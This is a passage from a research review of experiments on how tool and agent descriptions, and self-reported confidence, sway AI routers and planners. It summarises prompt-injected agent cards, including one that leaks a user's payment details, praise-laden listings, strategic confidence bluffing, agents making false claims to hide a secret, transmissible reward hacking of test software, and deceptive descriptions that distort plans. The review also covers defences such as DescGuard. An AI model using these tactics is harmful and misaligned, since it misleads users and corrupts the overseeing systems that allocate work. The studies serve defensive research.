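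|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 82% | 49% | 69% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 74% | 63% | 76% | 38% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 51% | 33% | 89% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 49% | 30% | 56% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 34% | 61% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 27% | 38% | 20% |

The fixed text did better than the automated search in five of the six models, so an attacker hardly needs the search. But neutral rewording removed most of the fixed text's advantage and left more of the search's. One likely reason is that the search had also changed names, while the defence reworded only descriptions. The attacking model also had instructions to slant factual claims, and the slant can remain after the tone changes. When the attacker practised against the defence, its share in DeepSeek Chat recovered from 49% to 60%.

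*ToolTweak* measures the total effect wording can have, but it can't separate the effects of different techniques, because the attacking model could mix praise, slanted facts and comparisons with rivals. In rare cases, Gemini as the attacker copied a competitor's name after its own attempts had failed, and the test software rejected the duplicate.

### Praise without an instruction

Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, tested the effect of praise on its own. Before collecting the data, Wang preregistered the hypotheses and analysis for the core of the work in a dated entry in the project's own code repository.

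In each trial of the praise study, a model read one request and two tool listings, and had to call exactly one of the tools. Both listings described the same function in the same words. One of them could also include praise or a specification, such as the grid resolution of a weather forecast, and neutral filler kept the lengths similar. The praise came in four kinds: superlatives, popularity among developers, approval from experts, and vague promises of good outcomes. A script confirmed that no praise phrase contained numbers, units or words about capabilities. Every trial was run with the listings in both orders. The study tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano on eleven kinds of tool and GPT-5.4-mini on only three because of the budget.

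When a tool's description combined all four kinds of praise, nano chose it 96% of the time, up from 53%, and mini chose it 90% of the time, up from 47%. Both gains are about 43 points (95% intervals: 39 to 49 for nano, 36 to 50 for mini). A single superlative added 31 points for nano and 39 for mini. A specification, which someone could check, had about the same effect, adding 28 and 40 points. The models had no way to test the specification, so a false one would presumably have worked just as well.

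The same preregistered analysis measured the effect of list order. When the two listings were identical, both models picked the first roughly 86% of the time and the second 14%, a gap of about 72 percentage points.

Wang then ran the locked analysis once on three kinds of tool held back for this purpose, two of them for mini. Stacked praise still added 35 points for nano and 31 for mini. No single kind of praise had a statistically significant effect after correction for multiple tests, so the preregistered hypotheses about praise formally failed on this set. But the set was too small to reliably detect effects smaller than 16 to 26 points from a single kind of praise. All the preregistered results are also provisional, because two independent raters had not yet finished checking the phrases for factual claims. Keeping or dropping the doubtful phrases will probably matter little, since every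 verdict stayed the same when Wang kept them all in a sensitivity analysis.

In an analysis chosen after seeing the data, Wang converts these effects into odds. Stacked praise multiplied a tool's odds of selection by about 23 for nano and 10 for mini. If the same multipliers held among ten otherwise equal tools, a single praised tool would get 23/(23 + 9), or 72%, of nano's tasks and 53% of mini's, though extending a two-tool result to ten tools is a stretch. The liar in the earlier ten-agent example also got 72% under the steeper of the two sharing rules. If every provider added the same praise, each would again get a tenth of the tasks, much as in Mittal's market with free claims.

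### When the praised tool can't do the job

If two tools are equally good, the user loses nothing when praise breaks the tie. Wang therefore also added praise to tools that could not do the task, and whose descriptions accurately stated the limit that ruled them out. In the preregistered analysis, stacked praise raised the rate at which nano picked the incapable tool from 6% to 18%, and mini's rate from 0% to 14%. The hypothesis also required at least two kinds of praise to have a significant effect on their own. Mini met that condition on the main set, but nano met it only on the held-out tools.

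A post hoc split found errors only where the tool's limit was a number, such as an email tool that could reach three recipients when the newsletter had 120 subscribers. In these cases, stacked praise raised nano's wrong picks from 16% to 51%, and mini's from 0% to 21%. With or without praise, neither model ever picked the incapable tool when the limit was categorical, such as a forecast service that covered only the United States when the request was about Nairobi.

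Even among the numeric limits, error rates varied. Given a 300 MB file and a choice between a tool limited to 5 MB and one limited to 2 GB, nano picked the wrong tool in 50% of trials without praise and 80% with it. For the newsletter, the figures were 0% and 20%. Differences in units may explain part of this, but the main set had only four kinds of tool with numeric limits, too few to be sure.

Praise hardly helped tools that asked for personal data the task didn't need, adding at most 3 points. In those trials, however, the request included a statement that no personal data was necessary, which gave the models a strong hint.

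A dishonest provider would not state a disqualifying limit. One of Wang's sanity checks suggests what a false limit could achieve. The edited listing stated the capability that the task needed, and its rival stated a worse one. This raised mini's picks of the edited tool by 50 percentage points from a roughly even split, about the maximum possible, and nano's by 43. The models saw only the text, so a provider that invented the capability would probably get much the same result. Providers may gain especially from faking categorical claims, because these settled the choice every time.

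### Structured fields, labels and warnings

Wang's second preregistered study compared three formats for describing the same pairs of capable and incapable tools. The first was ordinary prose, with praise for the incapable tool. The second put the function, the limit and the provider's sales text into separate labelled fields, and the third kept the fields but dropped the sales text. On numeric limits, nano picked the capable tool in 49% of trials with prose, 75% with fields and sales text, and 88% with fields alone. The figures for mini were 89%, 87% and 100%. Both preregistered hypotheses held on the main set, namely that fields without sales text beat prose and that adding the sales text back reduces the gain.

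The comparison between prose and bare fields changes two things at once, since the praise disappears along with the prose. Wang separated them post hoc by adding the praise study's results for prose without praise. For nano on numeric limits, the capable tool's share was:

| | No praise | Praise on the incapable tool |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 84% | 49% |
| Structured fields | 88% | 75% |

Nano compared numbers in prose fairly well when no praise appeared next to them, so the fields helped mostly by reducing the effect of the praise. For mini, the format made no clear difference, and only removing the sales text helped. On the held-out tools, nano again did better with the fields, while mini made no errors for the fields to correct.

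Wang recommends that registries show limits in separate fields, hide sales text from the agent that chooses, and shuffle the order of listings. This is sensible, but no one has tested a whole registry built this way. A false limit would look the same in a field as in prose, so the registry would still have to check what providers enter.

The tests of "Sponsored" labels and warnings are weaker evidence. They come from an earlier exploratory study that Wang did not preregister. It compared neutral descriptions with sales-heavy ones in five models, but the sales-heavy ones were also longer and contained words about capability. Without a label, the sales-heavy listing won about 68% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 95% with DeepSeek-V3. A "Sponsored" label, tested on three kinds of consumer tool, lowered its share by 26 to 34 percentage points in four models but by only 3 in DeepSeek-V3. In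 every model except Claude, the labelled tool still got more than half of the picks. A warning in the system prompt that some tools were commercial partners lowered the share by 12 points in Claude and had no detectable effect in the others. Wang chose the three kinds of tool partly because earlier runs had shown large effects on them. After allowing for the small number of kinds tested, several of the label effects, including Claude's, were no longer clearly different from zero.

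The exploratory study also tested fabricated statistics and endorsements. Adding them to a description full of praise lowered the tool's share by 2 points overall, but three of the four models were already picking it almost every time, so there was little room for an increase.

### List order and input fields

*Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) reports a newer test on five models from five companies. Each comparison changed the server's name, the tool's name, the description or the input schema (called the "parameter schema" in the paper). With three tools to choose from, the schema had the largest and most consistent effect. Descriptions that explained the inputs also helped a tool get chosen. Of 30 estimates for descriptions, 21 were clearly positive and none was clearly negative.

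Some schema effects came from tiny changes. When the researchers renamed an email tool's recipient field from `to` to `recipient_id`, the tool's share of selections in a two-tool choice fell to between 1% and 10%, probably because the new name suggested an internal identifier instead of an email address. Renaming the field `receiver` made little difference. When a request asked to copy in another person and only one tool had a field for that, all five models picked that tool in every valid trial, even when it was listed second. Li and colleagues did not run the tools, so a tool that accepted the field and then ignored it would have been picked too.

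These results also raise doubts about experiments with only two options. When two order-placing tools differed only in a name, all five models picked the first one in 92% to 100% of trials. A preference that strong leaves almost no chance of detecting the effect of a small difference in wording. Stronger wording can outweigh position in some models. In Wang's post hoc analysis, a praised tool in second place got 98% of nano's picks, more than the 76% for a plain tool in first place, but for mini the two rates were about equal.

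The direction of the order effect isn't stable either. In Wang's exploratory trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the second of two neutral listings 79% of the time. In Li and colleagues' trials, the same model strongly favoured the first. The two set-ups differed in several ways, including whether the model had to call a tool at all, so the preference may depend on the set-up as much as on the model. Running every trial in both orders removes this bias from the averages, but a real registry shows each router only one order at a time.

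Praise in a tool's description still seems to sway agents when they have more tools to choose from. The fixed text in *ToolTweak* worked among five tools. In a five-tool test from Wang's exploratory study, three models picked the tool with the sales-heavy description every time, and Claude picked it in 47% of trials, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

Most of the models in these experiments are small or old, and none is among the strongest now available. Claude's results are consistent with better models being more resistant to praise, but o4-mini was more susceptible than much smaller models, so capability alone may not be enough.

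### From tools to agents

A language model can choose an agent in much the same way as it chooses a tool. *SSR* (2026), a proposal for searching agent registries, describes the straightforward method as showing the model every agent card and asking it to pick. But A2A cards have no parameter schema, the part of a listing that mattered most in the tests by Li and colleagues, so their free text may influence the choice more. In a large registry, a search step may narrow the list first, and a card then has to match the search before the model reads its claims about the agent.

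*Agent In the Middle*, by a consultant on the SpiderLabs team at the security company LevelBlue, describes a test of this with actual agent cards. The set-up had a host agent and four dummy agents, and the user asked for the value of one pound in dollars. One card offered currency conversion. Another, for a rogue agent, listed broad competence and included an instruction to always choose that agent. The host chose the rogue agent. BGP routers would have made the opposite choice, because they prefer the more specific announcement.

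The rogue card mixed exaggeration with an instruction, so it is unclear from the demonstration which one worked. The host's printed reasoning described the currency agent as directly relevant but also cited the rogue agent's supposed priority, which suggests the instruction played a large part. The post reports one question to an unnamed model, so it shows that such a card can win but not how often. In the post's scenario, an attacker who has broken into one agent rewrites that agent's card to attract all the other agents' tasks and the data that come with them.

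Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* isolates the effect of instructions more cleanly, because the malicious card did not have to beat a rival. The company simulated a hotel booking in which a host agent could send web requests as well as delegate tasks. Instructions in the booking agent's card led the host's model to send the user's name, travel dates and payment card details to an outside address. The host then delegated the booking as usual, so the user might have noticed nothing. Keysight gives no success rate and uses the attack to promote its test software. Still, the example shows that judging cards only by which agent wins the task misses some of the danger. A description can also distort a host's plan without its agent being chosen.

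Larger tests on agents are beginning to appear. *A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tests six attacks on systems that use agent-to-agent protocols. According to *We Have All the Cards* (2026), two of them work through agent cards, one by spoofing a card and the other by "capability cloaking", the benchmark's term.

In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied false claims about which model an agent runs on, which someone could check. Each task had a coordinating agent and four subagents, one of which had a harmful private goal. The coordinator saw a label for each subagent, such as its model's name or whether it belonged to the coordinator's own model family. The coordinator obtained the harmful subagent's answer in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were true and 74.6% when they were reversed. The effect on the final outcome was smaller. The harmful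 answer controlled what the system did in 18.1% of tasks with true labels and 25.3% with reversed ones. In the paper's worked examples, the set of models also changed when the labels did, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

Mao and colleagues then tried two opposite remedies with one coordinating model, Minimax-M3, in three harnesses, the software environments that run the agents. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements, although the score for harmful outcomes got slightly worse in two harnesses. Proving to the coordinator that the labels were genuine made that score worse in all three. A verified label made the subagent more credible without showing whether its answer was safe. A router could go further than hiding labels by ignoring descriptions altogether and choosing agents by their tested performance.

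## Experiments on self-reported confidence

A confidence-based router sends the same task to several agents, asks each for an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100, and picks the agent with the highest score. The score takes almost no extra work to obtain and, unlike a fixed description, can fall when a task is hard.

A score that is too high may be an honest error or strategic inflation, in which a model reports more confidence than it has because a high score wins the work. A router can't distinguish the two from the score alone, but they need different remedies. In most of the experiments so far, the agents had nothing to gain from a high score, so these experiments mainly show how large the honest error is.

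### Ranking and calibration

Suppose an agent answers ten questions. It states 90% confidence in five answers, of which four are right, and 70% in the other five, of which two are right.

Good ranking means that more confident answers are more often right. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The agent has six right answers and four wrong ones, which make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 12 pairs, the same score in 10 and a lower score in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. A value below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to have higher scores than right ones.

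Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the two across groups of answers with similar stated confidence, weighted by group size. Here the gaps are 0.10 and 0.30, so the error is 0.20.

An agent can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If an agent states 60% confidence in each of ten answers and gets six right, its calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5. A client can trust the 60% figure but can't use it to tell which answers are right. A router that chooses between answers needs good ranking, while a client deciding whether an answer is safe to use needs good calibration.

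### Picking the surest agent

Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, audited this kind of router at Argonne National Laboratory. In their main data, three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, discussed 4,181 olympiad-style maths problems. Before each turn, every agent privately gave a candidate answer and a confidence score, and the most confident agent spoke. The agents' mean confidence was 79%, but only 52% of their answers were right. The scores still carried some information, with an AUROC of 0.72.

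That information hardly helped the router. The most confident agent's answer was right 49.7% of the time, compared with 49.0% for a random valid answer. The best simple rule, which added up the confidence behind each distinct answer, reached 50.1%. Even a perfect router would have reached only 54.9%, because often no agent had the right answer.

One reason is that copies of the same model mostly succeed or fail together. Only 1,184 of 11,122 turns included both a right and a wrong answer. Another is that the AUROC of 0.72 compares answers to different problems, while a router has to compare answers to the same problem. A model that reports more confidence on easy problems than on hard ones will score well on the first comparison. Within the mixed turns, the AUROC was only 0.57. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which answers were right. Its AUROC was 0.81, but as a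 router it reached just 49.9%, because its most useful input was the round of discussion, which is the same for every candidate in a turn.

Jiang and colleagues repeated the audit with Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, and with multiple-choice questions in biology.

| | gpt-oss, maths | gpt-oss, biology | Gemma, biology | Gemma, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean stated confidence | 79% | 73% | 88% | 84% |
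| Accuracy of all answers | 52% | 59% | 49% | 49% |
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Success when picking the surest agent | 49.7% | 53.2% | 39.9% | 36.2% |
| Success when picking a random valid answer | 49.0% | 56.9% | 45.5% | 47.4% |

Picking the most confident agent did worse than a random choice in three of the four cases, by as much as 11 percentage points. In one of those three, gpt-oss on biology, the AUROC was 0.64, so a decent overall AUROC doesn't guarantee that routing by confidence will help.

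### What recalibration can repair

Overconfidence is fairly easy to correct afterwards. Jiang and colleagues used isotonic regression, which replaces each stated score with the accuracy observed at about that level. It never maps a higher score to a lower value. On held-out gpt-oss maths answers, this cut the calibration error from 0.278 to 0.008, while the AUROC barely changed, from 0.721 to 0.720.

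In the ten-question example, the method would turn 90% into 80% and 70% into 40%. The calibration error would vanish, but the answers would keep their order, so the AUROC would still be 0.71 and the router would make the same choices. On maths, Gemma's higher scores went slightly more often with wrong answers. Isotonic regression can't reverse an order, so it could only merge scores into ties. The calibration error fell to 0.001, but the AUROC reached only 0.53. An agent that reported 49% for every answer would have done about as well on both measures.

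Corrected scores are more useful for deciding whether to accept an answer. Before the correction, gpt-oss gave 75% of its maths answers a confidence of at least 70%, and 59% of those were right. After the correction, only 14% of answers scored that high, but 91% of those were right, so a client could accept them and check the rest.

Recalibration could also help a router choose between different models, which the main audit could not test because its agents were identical. If one agent reports 95% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while another reports 80% and is right 80% of the time, a router that corrected each agent's confidence separately would send the task to the second.

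An agent may also change the answer it was confident about. In one problem, where the right answer was 27, the three agents proposed 27, 24 and 30, each with a confidence of 78. The tie-breaking rule picked the agent that had proposed 27, but that agent then announced 24. In the main data, the chosen agent changed its answer in about a fifth of turns. These changes did slightly more harm than good there, but they helped on balance in the other three cases.

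High confidence scores can also be much less reliable than lower ones. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) reports an extreme example from a game with hidden information, in which a language model was right in only 1 of the 62 cases where it captured a piece with a stated confidence of at least 50%. The model did worse than an uninformed guess, and these captures accounted for nearly all of the difference. The result comes from one model in one game, but a router that always picks the highest score would be particularly exposed to this kind of error.

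### Confidence after a discussion

Agents often see one another's answers before they settle on a final score. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) recorded how this affects the agents' confidence. Groups of three to seven agents answered questions in up to five rounds. From the second round on, each agent saw the others' answers, scores and explanations.

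Confidence rose by an average of 5.5 points in discussions that ended with the right answer and 10.5 points in those that ended with a wrong one. Final confidence averaged 93% and 89% respectively, which implies that the gap between the two groups shrank from roughly 9 points to less than 4. Agents also became more confident after changing their minds, by 7.4 points even when the final answer was wrong.

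Wrong answers may come more often from harder questions, where confidence starts lower and has more room to rise, so the comparison doesn't prove that discussion affects right and wrong groups differently. But confidence scores after the discussion separated right answers from wrong ones less well than scores before it. A router that uses confidence should probably collect it before the agents talk to each other.

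### Self-assessment combined with a track record

Self-assessment can still improve delegation if it isn't the only signal. In MetaCogAgent, a system by Wang and Shu (2026), an agent rates its confidence before it starts a task. The system then computes a score that gives a weight of 0.6 to the stated confidence and 0.4 to the agent's past success rate at that kind of task. If the score falls below a threshold, normally 0.5, the other agents assess themselves in the same way and the task goes to the one with the highest score.

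In one example, a coding agent received a task that mixed programming with probability. Its stated confidence was 0.45 and its past success rate in maths was 0.27, so its score was 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.27, or about 0.38. The task went to a reasoning agent, which had a score of 0.72 and solved it.

On 700 tasks, MetaCogAgent was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 73.7% for the best rival routing system and 77.1% for a majority vote among all three agents. Its calibration error was 0.087. Accuracy fell to 78.1% when the researchers removed the stated confidence, and to 79.2% when they stopped updating the track record, so both parts seem to help. But the evidence is limited because all three agents were GPT-4 with different instructions, GPT-4 also wrote the tasks, and the researchers ran the experiment once. The system also has to be told after each task whether the answer was right, which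 clients often don't know.

Wang and Shu did not test a dishonest agent, but their formula can be used to calculate how one would score. When stated confidence and track record disagree strongly, the threshold rises by 0.2 times the difference. An agent that always claims 100% and succeeds 20% of the time would score 0.68 against a raised threshold of 0.66, so it would keep the task. When another agent passes a task on, the threshold adjustment does not apply to the candidates. An agent that claims 100% and succeeds 30% of the time would then score 0.72 and beat an honest agent that states 70% and succeeds 70% of the time. Putting more weight on the track record would prevent this, but in the tests on honest agents, accuracy fell to 79.4% when the weight on stated confidence was only 0.3.

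### Training models to report their odds

Recalibration does not change the ranking, but training can improve it. One approach rewards a model for each answer by 1 − (*y* − *c*)², where *c* is its stated confidence and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is 60%, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.76, while stating 90% gives 0.67. Stating the true chance always gives the highest average reward, which makes this a *proper scoring rule*.

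*Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used such a reward in a system called MASCAL. One agent answers part of a question and passes on its answer, along with its confidence expressed as a probability. A second agent then decides whether to rely on that answer or search for more evidence. On questions that require several documents, MASCAL was right 59.0% of the time. The same pair of agents, trained only on the task and without confidence scores, reached 47.5%, below the 50.5% of a single trained agent.

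The second agent used the scores. When the researchers hid them from the trained system, accuracy dropped to 50.0%, and with random scores it was 49.3%. In a different set-up, where the second agent reviewed complete maths solutions, hiding the scores lowered accuracy by about one point and random scores lowered it by nearly six, so a bad signal can be worse than none. In a third set-up, where one agent merged two reports, removing the part of the training that directly corrected the probabilities lowered accuracy to 51.8%, below the 54.8% for agents that exchanged no confidence scores. But in the other set-ups, the system without this correction still beat the one without confidence scores.

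MASCAL calculates the model's confidence as a probability from its internal scores for two special tokens. When Fan and colleagues had the model write its confidence as text instead, accuracy on the document questions fell to 50.0%. A client using an outside provider can't see these internal scores, so it would have to trust the provider to calculate and report the right figure.

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model to predict, at each step of a long task, whether it would succeed. The tests used recorded attempts at simulated household chores, text games and online shopping. Training raised the AUROC of the model's predictions from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. Part of this gain reflected how far the attempt had progressed. For household chores and text games, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output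 did better than the trained model. After Hathidara removed the effect of these two factors, the trained model's predictions still had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.81.

When the agent trained on live household tasks, its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. It learned to recognise early on which tasks it would fail, but it was much worse at telling good and bad attempts at the same task apart. The Argonne audit found a similar pattern. Confidence seems to be a better guide to which tasks are hard than to which answer to a given task is best, so it may be more useful for deciding when to call in a stronger agent or a person than for choosing among similar agents.

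### When a high score pays

These training methods work because someone checks the answers and rewards accuracy. A provider that gets paid whenever a client chooses it has a different incentive. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies this case with a two-round model of an AI agent and a user.

In each round, the user has a task worth 1.00. She can do it herself at a cost of 0.50, or pay the agent 0.10 to try. The agent succeeds on 85% of easy tasks, so delegating one is worth 0.75 to her after the fee. It succeeds on only 15% of hard tasks, so delegating one is worth 0.05. She therefore wants to delegate the easy tasks and keep the hard ones, but only the agent knows which is which. It reports high or low confidence to her, and it earns its fee whether or not it succeeds. Some agents are always honest, and others strategically report whatever earns them the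 most. Agents also differ in ability, with easy tasks making up 80% of an able agent's work and 20% of a less able one's. The user doesn't know which type of agent she has, and she sees how it performed only if she delegates.

Honest reporting by everyone can't be an equilibrium. If the user believed that all agents were honest, she would take every high report to mean an easy task. Even easy tasks fail 15% of the time, so she would blame a failure on bad luck. A strategic agent with a hard task could then claim high confidence, collect the fee and keep its reputation. In Mittal's lemons market, free claims end up meaning nothing, but here a high report keeps some meaning because some agents are honest, and strategic agents profit from that.

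How often a strategic agent bluffs depends on what it would lose by failing. If its reputation is strong enough to survive a failure, it always bluffs. If a failure would lose it the next fee, bluffing on a hard task earns a fee now but has an 85% chance of losing the next one. The agent then bluffs every time if it values the present fee at more than 0.85 times the next, which means the present round has more than about 46% of the total weight. Below that point, it bluffs on only some hard tasks. It can't stop completely, because the user would then excuse failures again and bluffing would carry no penalty.

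Arghal and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b play the agent and told it the true odds for each task, so that any false report would reflect incentives and not a misjudgement. Across 100 combinations of user beliefs and weights on the first round, the model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had only a 15% chance of completing. It reported 98% of the easy tasks correctly. The model bluffed on only 72% of hard tasks in the combinations where the theory predicts a bluff every time, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate.

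The prompt described the model as strategic, instructed it to maximise its payoff and allowed it to make false reports. The experiment shows that a model can follow an incentive to exaggerate, but it can't show how often agents in real use would do so without such a prompt.

In a second test, the model answered real multiple-choice maths questions and estimated its chances of being correct. Its mean confidence exceeded its accuracy by 9.6 percentage points outside the game and by 19.2 points in it. Roughly half of the overconfidence in the game was therefore honest error, and the incentives added the rest. The scores also became less informative, as the difference in mean confidence between right and wrong answers fell from 28.5 points to 13.9. Recalibration can't restore the lost information.

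### What inflation costs the user

Using the 56% rate in their two-round model, Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who takes reports at face value loses 68% of what she could have gained from honest agents. Even a user who knows how strategic agents report cannot avoid 71% of that loss, because the reports no longer contain the information she needs.

A less able agent receives 20 easy tasks and 80 hard ones in every 100. At the measured rates, it sends about 20 high reports on easy tasks and 45 on hard ones. Its success rate on tasks with a high report is then about 36%, while the user needs at least 60% for delegation to be worthwhile. If she knows this, she should never delegate, but she then loses the 20 easy tasks the agent would have done well. Recalibrating the report to 36% would make it accurate, but she still could not use it to identify the easy tasks.

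The loss depends heavily on what share of the agents are able. If all of them are strategic, a user who believes their reports does worse than with no agent unless at least 64% of them are able. These figures depend on the fees and success rates chosen for the model, so they are illustrations, not estimates for any real market.

A proper scoring rule would not easily fix this, because the reported confidence also determines who gets the work. An agent that honestly reports low confidence doesn't get the task, so it earns no fee and produces no result to score. Arghal and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such rules can fail when forecasters have a stake in the decision. Chen and colleagues' auction avoids part of this problem by charging the winner for failed answers, but it still needs a reliable evaluator.

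### False claims that protect a secret

An agent might also misstate what someone can do for reasons other than money. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates a company in which personal agents assign work on behalf of four employees. Two data scientists, Alice and Carol, have to take different tasks. One task means working with Bob, whom both want to avoid because of past harassment. They have told only trusted colleagues about it, and the agents' instructions forbid revealing private information, but the agent that chairs the discussion keeps asking for reasons.

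Both women are better prepared for the task with Bob, and their agents have read messages that show this. An agent that says its employee is a better fit for the other task is therefore making a false capability claim. The claim is about a person rather than the agent itself, but it is used in the same way, to decide who gets which task.

Of 140 agents running on seven open-weight models, 135 tried to avoid the task with Bob. Although nobody had told them to deceive, 41 of these made false claims about task fit or logistics, and another 66 gave a true but secondary reason as the real one. Most of the false claims exaggerated real past work, and only 8 of the 41 were entirely invented. In 20 of the 41 cases, the agent acknowledged in its written reasoning beforehand that the claim was false, but 18 of those agents then convinced themselves to dismiss the objection.

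With stronger instructions to keep secrets, the share of agents that revealed the wish to avoid Bob fell from 71% to 1%. But the share that made false claims rose from 21% to 28%, and the share that deceived nobody fell from 38% to 21%. Two newer closed models made false claims less often: Claude Opus 5 in 4 of 20 cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2 of 20. All these results come from one scenario, designed so that an agent could not be honest, keep the secret and get the task its employee wanted all at once, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary delegation.

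A provider agent could face a similar conflict if its operator gave it private reasons to want or avoid certain work, and simply telling it to be honest may not resolve the conflict. When Taraz and colleagues told the agents never to lie for their employees, around 30 in 100 still made false claims. The number that did so without first acknowledging the falsehood in their reasoning rose from 9 to 16, so a monitor that searched the reasoning for admitted lies would have caught fewer of them.

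## Experiments on how one false description affects other agents

A false claim can also harm honest agents in three ways. With *diverted tasks*, the router sends the misreporting agent work that a better agent would have done. With *distorted plans*, the planner reads the false description and gives honest agents worse instructions. With *copied errors*, other agents repeat the claim, build on a wrong result or pick up a bad method. Refusing to give the misreporting agent any work stops only the diverted tasks.

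### A false record of passed tests

The experiments on tool listings and confidence scores mostly measured diverted tasks. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) adds a case in which the agent's track record is itself false. The researchers trained small open models on programming problems, using test software that a program could trick. The models learned to make the software report a pass for programs that didn't solve the problem. This is a form of *reward hacking*, or earning a good score without doing the intended work.

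An orchestrator model then chose among four coders, one of which had learned to cheat. The researchers showed it each coder's earlier submissions, pass record, size and cost. For comparison, they replaced the cheating coder with a clean version of the same model, with the same name and cost figures. Several orchestrators chose the cheating coder more often than its clean version, and still did so when the researchers hid size and cost.

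These orchestrators had more information than an agent's description of itself, but the extra information didn't protect them. A router that relies on results needs tests that the agents can't influence.

### One description that changes the whole plan

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied distorted plans in *Misleading the Planner through Deceptive Resumes*. Their system had a planner and seven workers, which handled databases, web searches, documents, media, Python code, terminal commands and general reasoning. The planner read a description of each worker, split the user's request into subtasks, assigned them and wrote instructions for each. The tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step problems that involve web pages, spreadsheets, images and other files.

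The researchers changed only the database worker's description. They kept its accurate account of what the worker did and added text meant to influence the planner. The worker itself, the other six descriptions and the user's requests stayed the same.

The eight versions of the added text fall into three classes. Some changed how the planner split up the work, for example by presenting small subtasks as safer. Others changed which worker got a subtask by praising or disparaging one of the other workers. The rest changed the instructions, for example by presenting exhaustive searches as necessary.

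| What the added text promoted | Change in the plans | Tasks solved | Tokens per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original description) | – | 84.31% | 1.52 million | 902 s |
| Many small subtasks | Subtasks per task rose from 2.0 to 6.3 | 68.63% | 1.56 million | 1,912 s |
| One large subtask | Subtasks per task fell from 2.0 to 1.0 | 72.55% | 1.03 million | 638 s |
| Repeated checking | Share of subtasks that only check others rose from 5% to 49% | 56.86% | 3.22 million | 1,769 s |
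| Using the terminal worker | Its share of plans rose from 2% to 13% | 72.55% | 1.51 million | 862 s |
| Avoiding the web worker | Its share of plans fell from 60% to 4% | 37.25% | 0.19 million | 521 s |
| Exhaustive effort | Share of subtasks asking for needless work rose from 40% to 54% | 66.67% | 2.04 million | 1,252 s |
| Not passing on intermediate results | Share of subtasks omitting a needed result rose from 20% to 56% | 72.55% | 1.45 million | 887 s |
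| Relying on prior assumptions | Share of subtasks settling an ambiguity too early rose from 10% to 19% | 74.51% | 1.29 million | 885 s |

Keeping the web worker out of plans did the most damage. It also cut token use by 87%, because the system skipped the research it needed, so a client who looked only at the bill would have seen an improvement. Repeated checking more than doubled token use, and the system still solved far fewer tasks.

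The success rates all correspond to whole numbers of solved tasks out of 51, so the largest drop is from 43 to 19, which is hard to attribute to chance. The smallest drop, from 43 to 38, could partly be due to chance.

These effects did not require the database worker to do anything. In one example, the user asked how many more layers one language model's encoder has than another's. The original plan had two web searches and a subtraction. After the added text disparaged the web worker, the plan had only one step, which told the reasoning worker to determine both numbers and subtract them without looking anything up. The database worker appeared in neither plan, and its provider gained no work.

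Yu and colleagues repeated three of the attacks with six planning models, and the plans changed in the intended direction every time. In OWL, a different multi-agent system, disparaging the web worker lowered the success rate from 68.63% to 46.00%. The attacks also distorted plans when the researchers replaced their own descriptions with ones from public marketplaces. Their survey of 32,000 marketplace descriptions suggests that the text added in such attacks would not stand out there.

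These experiments are only partly about capability claims. Most of the added text was advice to the planner and did not overstate the database worker's own skill. The two versions about the terminal and web workers come closest, but they misrepresent the skill of other agents. The results are good evidence that one provider's text can damage work that never passes through that provider. They don't show how much damage a provider would do by simply exaggerating its own agent's skill.

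### Removing everything except the worker's own interface

Yu and colleagues also built a defence, DescGuard, which rewrites a worker's description once, when the worker joins the system, so the planner never sees the original. The rewritten description keeps only what the worker does, what input it accepts, what output it returns and what limits apply to its use. DescGuard doesn't try to judge whether the description's author is malicious.

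1. Fixed rules remove invisible characters and leftover web formatting, and standardise the remaining characters.
2. A language model tones down emphasis, such as capital letters, exclamation marks and forceful words.
3. The model extracts statements that belong to one of the four categories and describe this worker. It discards advice on planning and any statement about how other workers should act. If the description says nothing about a category, the model leaves it empty.
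4. The model restates what is left as facts about the worker. "Give me a file path", for example, would become a statement that the worker accepts file paths. Claims without clear bounds, such as "broad coverage", are dropped.

A separate model call checks the output of each of the last three steps and sends back any output that fails, with a reason. Output that still fails after a set number of attempts never reaches the planner. The system also marks the start and end of the untrusted text with random strings, so that the text's author can't easily forge the boundary and slip in instructions.

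The researchers tested DescGuard on one attack from each class:

| Attack | Solved without DescGuard | Solved with DescGuard | Change in the plans with DescGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small subtasks | 68.63% | 86.27% | Subtasks per task fell from 6.30 to 2.19 |
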